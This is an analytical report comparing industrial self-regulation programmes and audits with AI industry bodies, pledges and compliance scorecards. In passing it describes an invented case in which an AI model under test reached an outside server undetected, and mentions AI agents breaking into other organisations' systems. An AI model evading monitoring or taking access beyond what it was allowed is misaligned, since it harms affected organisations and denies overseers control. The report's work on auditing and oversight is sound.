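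This time Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that has to cut these emissions anyway can follow the code's section on pollution at little extra cost, so it is more likely to join. The equipment it installs cleans the air leaving the plant but does not prevent falls or explosions. From this, they estimated that the code had reduced accidents at members' plants from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69 per cent.

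That figure is hard to believe. It implies that without the code, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members had. The estimates are also inconsistent. Accidents that involved process safety or a breach of the code are a subset of all accidents, yet the model estimates 6.70 of them per 100 plants without the code, well above the 4.31 for all accidents. The overall reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the model shows no significant reduction in fatal accidents.

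A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with a similar plant outside the association, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a cut of just under a third, which is much more plausible and still worthwhile.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a reasonable explanation for why the code might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents cost a company money in damage, insurance and liability, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention. The code encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the annual reports and face executives from leading firms at regional meetings. Workers also had an obvious interest in making safety measures work. Cutting pollution, however, usually requires new equipment, and a company might get little in return because much of the pollution was legal.

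### After outside certification

Defenders of Responsible Care reply that these studies covered a version that no longer exists. When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's results, an industry spokesman, Yosie, answered that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. The trade journalist Basta later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing. The objection is fair, since the early studies' data end in 1996 and 2001. King and Lenox had themselves hoped that outside verification would let the code fulfil its promise.

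The association had first tried a gentler form of checking, in which people from other companies in the industry reviewed each member's procedures from 1996 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In 1992, a campaign group had telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about their policies, which the code obliged them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, after peer review had begun, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to share the information.

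From 2005 the association required every member to get certified by an independent auditor. Members had to get their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Researchers could then measure how much members' plants changed after 2005 and subtract the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This should remove most of the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession or a new law.

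*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used this method and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An early draft had suggested a reduction, and Li and colleagues cited that draft in 2014 as evidence that certification could work.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. But serious accidents are so rare that certification could have prevented a sizeable share of them without the study detecting it. The 2014 version covered 1,460 plants over 16 years and contained only 150 accidents, about 55 of them at members' plants. If those 55 were spread evenly over time, about 21 would have occurred after certification began. A cut of one third would mean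 seven fewer, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by four or five.

| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | No faster improvement, perhaps slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 0.66 or 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year, depending on method |
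| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No discernible change |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No significant change |

The defenders are therefore only partly right. The association did add outside checks, but nobody has shown that these reduced emissions or accidents. According to Li and colleagues, the association recognised by 2002 that American law had caught up with the code's requirements, which left auditors with less to improve. Auditors also certified management systems, and a company with a well-documented system can still have high emissions.

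These studies also can't show what sanctions would achieve, because the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the code, as Li and colleagues reported in 2014. They also had to guess which firms were members between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to tell them despite repeated calls and e-mails. If researchers can't find out who belongs to a programme, customers and neighbours will struggle to reward its members or to shame those that leave.

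### Which firms join

King and Lenox also tested club theory's prediction that a programme without checks will attract poor performers. In 1990, companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members of the association. Large companies, those with well-known names and those that made mostly chemicals were also more likely to be members, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

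This does not quite prove that the code attracted polluters. The association was more than a century old, and existing members had to adopt the code when it was introduced, so many of the dirtier companies had joined for other reasons. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They also polluted somewhat more than firms that stayed out, but so did firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

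Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes and found that poor performers were more likely to join where the association could not credibly threaten to expel them. This is to be expected, since a company that knows it will fail an inspection gains little from a membership it would soon lose in public. But a comparison of four programmes in different industries can't establish that the threat of expulsion caused the difference. An association willing to expel members may differ from the others in many ways, including how much its customers care about members' performance.

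An investigator who sends a recommendation to an industry association can't assume that its members are more careful than other firms. The association may still be worth using, because if the worst performers belong to it, its guidance goes to the firms that most need to change, although they may be the least willing to act on it.

### Certified management standards

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. A company that wants a certificate must write an environmental policy, set its own objectives, assign responsibilities, check its progress and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor then confirms that this system exists and is in use. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions.

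Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash tested the standard in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) on more than 3,000 American plants that the government regulates as major sources of air pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for each plant's history of pollution and compliance and for its decision to seek a certificate. Michael Toffel reached a similar conclusion in 2006 with a different method, though Li and colleagues note that he found larger gains among early adopters. King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak, by contrast, found in 2005 that certification was a sign to outsiders that a company was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions.

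Certified companies can have a safer or cleaner record because certification improved them or because better companies seek certification. Suppose that factories without a certificate have five injuries a year per 100 workers, while factories about to seek one have four. After certification, the second group's rate falls to 3.2. The gap between the two groups is now 1.8 injuries, but 1.0 of it existed before certification, which caused only the remaining 0.8. A customer may not care about the distinction, since the certified supplier is safer either way. It matters to an association that is considering making the certificate compulsory, because compulsion can reproduce only the reduction of 0.8.

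Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel separated the two effects in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), a study of OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They used confidential government records of injuries at American workplaces. The standard attracted workplaces that were already safer, and certification was followed by about 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses than at similar workplaces without it. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary standard can change what happens in workplaces. But the researchers could not assign certificates at random, and managers who seek one may be making other improvements at the same time.

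That may explain why ISO 14001 looks better than certified Responsible Care, although the two overlap so much that companies could meet the chemical association's certification requirement with RC 14001, which combines them. Companies usually seek ISO 14001 because a customer demands it or because their managers want to improve. The chemical association required certification of all its members at once, including those that had no such reason. If much of the benefit comes from motivation, an association can't produce that part of the benefit by making the certificate a condition of membership.

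### Companies under government surveillance

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds and reports its own violations can receive a lower penalty, and in return it promises the agency that it will police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Toffel followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that made this promise later complied better with the law.

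Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor record or had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Frequent inspections let a company that means to improve see that its rivals can't get away with doing less, while a company that signs only to escape a penalty has what it wanted once the threat has passed. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

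*Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms may be willing to comply voluntarily, but only if somebody compels the minority who would otherwise free-ride. The companies in all the American studies were already subject to federal inspectors and reporting laws. Nobody has measured how Responsible Care or ISO 14001 would perform in an industry without such inspectors or laws, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that they would perform worse.

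### The auditors of Gujarat

Unlike the studies above, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) assigned companies to a programme at random and checked whether the auditors were honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client to a more lenient one.

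With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial at 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the other 240 as they were. The new arrangement changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating a price with the plant.
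3. Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors missed almost nine in ten violations of the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors simply wrote down a passing number.

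Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The false readings therefore resulted mainly from how auditors were hired and paid, and replacing dishonest individuals would probably have achieved little.

The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If plants' emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions. An accurate report posed the greatest risk to these plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Truthful audits would probably have had much less effect if nobody with power over the plants had read them.

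The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without rechecks might let auditors save effort by inventing readings, and rechecks alone might fail if the plant still chose the auditor. Auditors were also unusually easy to check in this setting, because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number. Even so, this is the best evidence on how to organise an audit. It is directly relevant to ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, whose auditors normally work for the companies they certify, and to the outside auditors that AI companies have promised.

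### What the more successful programmes had in common

Andrew King suggests in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that three features distinguish effective programmes. These programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, they have impartial checks, often by third parties, and they give members a forum for revising the rules. Short and Toffel's study supports outside pressure and the Gujarat trial supports impartial checks, but the evidence for forums is weaker. Responsible Care's forums held thousands of meetings a year, yet its members cut emissions no faster than other companies.

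The Gujarat trial also shows that "third-party" is too loose a description. The auditors on both sides of the trial were third parties, but those on one side left most of the violations unreported. Responsible Care certification was also a third-party check, and it had no measurable effect. The successful arrangement differed in that the plant did not choose or pay its auditor, somebody rechecked the auditor's work, and a regulator could act on the findings.

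Two results don't fit this pattern. OHSAS 18001 seems to have reduced injuries, and Responsible Care may have reduced accidents in its early years, although neither had independent rechecks or a regulator behind it. Companies had their own reason to improve, because injuries and accidents cost them money. Voluntary programmes may be enough where managers would benefit from a change they have overlooked. Where a change mainly benefits outsiders, such as cutting pollution, there is little evidence that a programme works unless somebody can detect and penalise firms that do nothing.

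### From emissions to rare disasters

A rare disaster falls between these two kinds of harm. It could ruin the company responsible, which gives the company a reason to take precautions. But the victims' losses may far exceed what the company could pay, and managers who have never seen such a disaster may treat it as somebody else's problem. A precaution against it therefore looks more like pollution control than accident prevention, especially if it is expensive or delays a product.

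Disasters are also too rare for studies like these. If six companies each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, the expected number over ten years would be 0.06, or 0.03 if a programme halved the risk. In either case there would almost certainly be none. Even in the chemical industry, with more than a thousand plants, there were too few serious accidents for researchers to tell whether certification helped.

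Researchers can't simply count a more common harm instead. Responsible Care appears to have affected pollution and accidents differently at many of the same plants in the same years, so success on one measure is weak evidence of success on another. BP's executives mistakenly took low injury rates as a sign that the Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon rig were safe.

Inspectors would have to measure the precautions directly, and they could use the Gujarat method. In the invented case of the AI company that failed to monitor its test systems, an auditor could run the drill with the forbidden connection. A few weeks later, a second team, neither chosen nor paid by the companies it checked, could repeat the drill at a random sample of companies. If the auditor reported that the alarm reached the engineer, but it did not in the second drill, either the report was false or the precaution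 had since lapsed.

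## AI industry bodies and joint pledges: what they require and report

The companies that build the most capable AI models share an industry forum, and three of them are planning a standards body. Several have backed joint pledges and principles, including two that appeared between September and December 2026. An investigator who found a weakness at one developer could send a recommendation to any of these groups. Whether the other developers would act on it depends on what the group can require of them and whether outsiders can find out what they did.

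### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 the only major developer outside it was Elon Musk's xAI, according to TechCentral, a South African news site.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives three conditions for membership. A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must demonstrate a track record of safety through documents, review processes and research. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the Forum. The report lists no duty to follow the Forum's advice after joining and no procedure for removing a member that ignores it.

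The Forum's board has six people, one from each member firm, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. The companies that would have to follow the Forum's advice therefore also govern the Forum. Nuclear operators likewise govern their own institute, INPO, but it sends teams into every plant and rates what they find. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, too little to pay for many inspectors.

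### Reports, grants and the missing record of adoption

The Forum's annual report lists nine short issue briefs, on subjects such as biological risks and basic security, and four longer technical reports. The technical reports cover how to assess a model's dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which has awarded $4 million to 12 recipients and, in November 2025, more than $5.2 million to another 11. One group of recipients wrote a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help someone solve problems in lab work on viruses. An industry body is well suited to this work because every developer can use a good test, but each company still has to run it on its own models and act on a bad result.

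Much of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance describes what companies already do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* discusses "emerging industry practices" and is explicitly "not a description of any single organization's methodologies". The brief on security sets out how firms currently protect their models, and the one on biological risk presents an emerging consensus. A member that follows guidance describing its existing practices hasn't adopted anything new. To detect adoption, an outsider would need to know which practices were new to each company when the guidance appeared, and guidance written from a "field-wide perspective" does not include that information.

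The Forum publishes no record of which member adopted which advice. The nearest substitute is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It names 12 companies, including all six Forum members, that have published a frontier safety policy. Such a policy sets out the capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them.

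That is some evidence of adoption, but only weak evidence of the Forum's influence. The other six companies on the list aren't members, and many developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such policies. The Forum also admits only firms with a record of safety work, so its members might have published policies without it.

### Warnings between competitors

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed their agreement to share information. It covers three kinds:

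- flaws in AI models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Companies that receive the information may use it only for safety and security, for example to test their models or improve their defences. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.

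The scope is deliberately narrow and might exclude some useful lessons. In the invented case of the company that failed to monitor its test systems, it could report that its model had reached an outside server, since that may be a sign of autonomy. The missing monitoring might not qualify, because it is a flaw in the company's own network rather than in a model. Competitors might then learn what the model did but not why nobody noticed for two days.

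The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that since the signing, members "have successfully shared" information of the kinds covered, including collections of jailbreaks. Elsewhere the Forum claims that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Most trade associations don't make claims about practice when they report on their guidance. But the Forum doesn't name the firms, specify the improvements or give the number of warnings, so readers can't tell whether six companies are exchanging information every week or one is sending nearly all of it.

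Because the agreement is voluntary, a member could free-ride in this way. In a group of six, the others would probably notice and would have grounds to complain, since members must intend to contribute, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

There are good reasons to keep the contents secret. A detailed description of a jailbreak would help attackers as well as defenders. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies share less if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants voluntary sharing kept separate from formal incident reports to governments, and suggests that near misses should usually be shared voluntarily. INPO's confidential inspections provide some support for this argument.

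The objection is that a company can cite its Forum membership as a sign of care whether or not it acts on any warning, and outsiders cannot check. INPO's secrecy has the same drawback, but the chief executives of nuclear companies see one another's ratings, and a federal regulator also inspects the plants. The Forum has announced nothing comparable to these ratings.

The Forum could answer much of the objection without revealing any jailbreaks by publishing each year how many warnings each member sent, how many it received and how many it acted on within, say, 30 days. A company might inflate its total with trivial warnings, but one that sent none and fixed nothing would still be visible. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The figures would then be more useful, because the companies would know one another less well.

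### A standards authority modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful models before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by the industry and supervised by the government.

Under Hassabis's design, as TechCentral described it, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States. In line with club theory, Hassabis expected companies to volunteer early because being tested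 would mark them as important, which he called a "prestige kind of asset".

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month the plan seemed to have lost its government backing. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead on their own after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This account comes from *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites the technology publication The Information and did not verify the account independently.

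The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to other press reports that Stan summarises, its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reporting and the certification of external auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce them.

FINRA has powers that a private AI authority would lack unless Congress granted them. US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can't simply keep trading with the public. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without such a law for AI, a developer that disliked the Standards Authority's verdict could resign and release its model anyway.

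Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks international standards bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. TechCentral quotes him as saying that with voluntary compliance, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". That may be a little too strong, since oil refiners have voluntarily reported their accidents for years. But reporting accidents costs a refiner much less than delaying a product would cost an AI company.

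Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Whether or not he is right, a company that thinks its larger rivals wrote the rules for their own benefit has a reason not to join. The authority's standards would then apply only to the companies that drafted them.

As of early December 2026, the authority still appeared to be only a plan. The companies aimed to launch it at the end of the year or in early 2027, and a report that it had already launched came from an unreliable website.

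### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the company's management system, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The British Standards Institution, which issues such certificates, sells separate assessments of a particular product's risks and of how well a finished application performs.

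The certificate shows customers that the company has policies and procedures for governing AI, but not that anyone has tested its models. In the invented case, an auditor might confirm that the company reviews the risks of its test systems without opening a forbidden connection to see whether the alarm works.

The standard resembles ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Researchers still dispute ISO 14001's effect on pollution, and the AI standard is too new to have a comparable record. Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there changed the rules.

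### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the accord's other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

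The text fills one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
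3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The first layer would cover monitoring traffic from test systems, so the Accord includes something close to what the reviewers in the invented case would recommend. The signatories also agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each must have its own team, auditor and committee. A signatory therefore can't easily argue that a competitor's auditor is enough, even though the pledge is joint.

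The Accord is voluntary, and its text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

The companies are to hire their own auditors, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits those auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The Accord's third layer, as Crowell & Moring summarise it, includes none of the safeguards that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The planned Standards Authority might fill part of the gap by certifying auditors, although three of the companies under audit would have created it.

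Competition law may also limit how hard the signatories push one another. They have promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. INPO's chief executives could confront a colleague about a badly run plant, but an AI company's lawyers might well advise against anything that looks like rivals jointly deciding when a product is safe enough to sell.

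### Dates agreed in December

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set the first dates. The White House's statement, as reported by CNA, lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The last column below lists suggested evidence that would show an outsider that a company had done what it agreed to do.

| Date | What the companies agreed | Evidence that a company had done it |
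|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the team's head and its power to stop a test or a release |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and what the contract allows it to inspect |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, and a drill showing that the controls meet them |
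| 31 January 2027 | To "aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | The committee's members, the date of its meeting and its findings |

These dates were all in the future when the White House published them. A company that had agreed to hire an auditor had announced a plan, the first of the five steps of uptake. Hiring the auditor would be adoption. Only the auditor's findings could show whether staff follow the controls, and none of the five dates is for findings.

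Some of the deadlines are also easy to meet. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, so a company might meet the first deadline without hiring anybody. "Minimum internal standards" seems to mean standards that each company writes for itself, and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care shows that such standards can require very little. A company that tries but fails to convene a board committee by 31 January has still technically met that commitment.

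News reports differ on how firm the dates are. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that the dates have been described as binding deadlines, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. "Binding" seems the wrong word for a date with no known penalty, and certainly for one a company only aims to meet.

The government has other ways to hurt a developer. In June the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under export controls, and the company had to disable them worldwide for about two weeks. A signatory may reasonably want to keep the administration happy. But officials used that power without a published procedure, and the White House's statement doesn't connect it to the Accord, so a company can't tell whether meeting the Accord's dates would protect it.

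The dates are still an improvement on an undated promise. On 1 January a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and even a refusal would be informative. This is much like sending each company its own letter with a deadline, which the e-mail experiments suggest will get more replies than a single letter addressed to all of them.

### British advice, royal principles and a call from Paris

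Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The paper describes the controls the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute worries that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and will instead help the industry agree on best practice, which could later feed into formal standards.

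Most advisers never see inside the firms they advise. The institute has tested frontier models in partnership with industry for three years, so it may notice whether a developer has taken its advice. But it might be slow to report this publicly if it needed that developer's goodwill to test the next model.

The Dumfries House Principles are much more general. King Charles III invited leaders of the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. After further private discussions, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles on 4 December. They include keeping decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care in human hands.

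Sources disagree on whether any company has signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to signatories such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and Amazon only as participants who helped develop the text, and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), no company has formally signed, and the principles carry no enforcement or reporting requirement. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but its account fits the foundation's careful wording better than the BBC's does.

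The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle on the division of responsibility: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Though many people would accept this as ethics, it is close to useless as an instruction, because a developer and the company that deploys its model can each decide that the other has the larger share. On the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself, the principles call for international agreement, which leaves much of the work to governments.

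A separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, contains more specific promises. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed it with six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when something goes wrong. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Cohere's signature suggests that it disagrees with the larger developers mostly about who writes the rules.

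### Comparing the bodies and pledges

| Body or pledge | Who is named | Deadline for companies | Outside check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | None published | None that the public can see | None published |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Three companies behind the plan | None yet | Testing before release and certified auditors, if it launches as planned | Not yet explained |
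| ISO/IEC 42001 | Each certified company | Set by the certificate's renewal | An auditor examines the management system | Loss of the certificate |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An external auditor that the company hires | None announced |
| AI Security Institute's agenda | Frontier developers in general | None, since nothing is mandatory | Possibly the institute's own testing | None |
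| Paris call | Ten companies | None reported | Some independent testing | Unclear |
| Dumfries House Principles | Participants in the drafting | None | None | None |

Of the joint pledges, only the Accord has named companies, dates and an outside check, and even it has no announced penalty. ISO/IEC 42001 has a penalty, since a certificate can lapse, but the standard applies to a company's procedures rather than its models.

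Anthropic and OpenAI have joined or helped with the Forum, the planned authority, the Accord, the Paris call and the Dumfries principles. If either company starts to monitor its test systems properly in 2027, it will be very hard to tell which of the five led to the change. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but didn't sign the Accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but don't belong to the Forum. A recommendation sent to only one of these groups would miss two large companies, so an investigator who wanted to reach all eight would do better to write to each company.

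Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, so a rough test of its effect would be to ask all eight companies in February 2027 whether an independent auditor is examining their safety controls. If only the six signatories have an auditor, the Accord probably made a difference. If all eight have one, the cause may instead be state action, since Illinois has passed a law on safety audits and California has set up a process for validating AI auditors. With only eight companies, either result could be a coincidence. The answers would be much more informative if the companies also let someone read the auditors' reports.

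## Scorecards of AI companies' compliance with joint commitments

Researchers have checked how well AI companies kept two joint pledges. Companies made the first to the White House under President Joe Biden in 2023, and a partly different group made the second at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither pledge provided for inspectors, so the researchers relied mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

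### Eight promises and thirty indicators

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to "red-team" their models (attack them to find dangerous weaknesses), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

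*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments. It divides these into 30 indicators taken word for word from the pledge, with two to seven per commitment. A company gets one point for each indicator if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes. The researchers used documents gathered by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

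Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole group then settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time. The two disagreed partly because the pledge is vague. For example, it commits companies to "protecting children" without specifying what they must do. Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

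### Anthropic's score on model weights

The commitment on model weights has three indicators, and Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic on them as follows:

1. Keeping the weights in a secure environment: Anthropic described several protections, including controls that require two people. One point.
2. Detecting threats from insiders: Anthropic's safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, indicated that the company had a programme for this. One point.
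3. Limiting access to staff who need it: the policy covered tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to the weights. No point.

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67 per cent. It probably does restrict access to its weights, since two-person controls would make little sense otherwise, but it lost the point because a document did not say so. The two points it won are no more reliable, because nobody outside the company tested whether the controls work. On the five steps of uptake, most points are evidence that a company adopted a policy. They are evidence of practice only where the commitment is to publish something, such as reports on a model's limitations.

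### Results by company and commitment

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, and Apple last with 13.3 per cent. The average is 53.3 per cent in the published results, but 54 in the paper's abstract and 52 on the journal's web page. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6. The September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues doubt a late start explains the gap. They suspect the first group's business was already closer to what the pledge required.

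Adding up the companies' individual scores gives separate averages for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and the other ten signatories.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% | 35% |
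| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

The highest average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet received full marks on the four indicators about such models. Without those indicators, the overall average falls to 47 per cent.

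The lowest published average, 17 per cent for the security of model weights, counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, among 11 companies that scored zero. A table in the longer version of the study gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent, still the lowest. This is worrying if a thief needs to break into only one company, but some of the 11 companies hardly develop models of their own and have little to steal. Meta, which also scored zero, had made the weights of its main models public.

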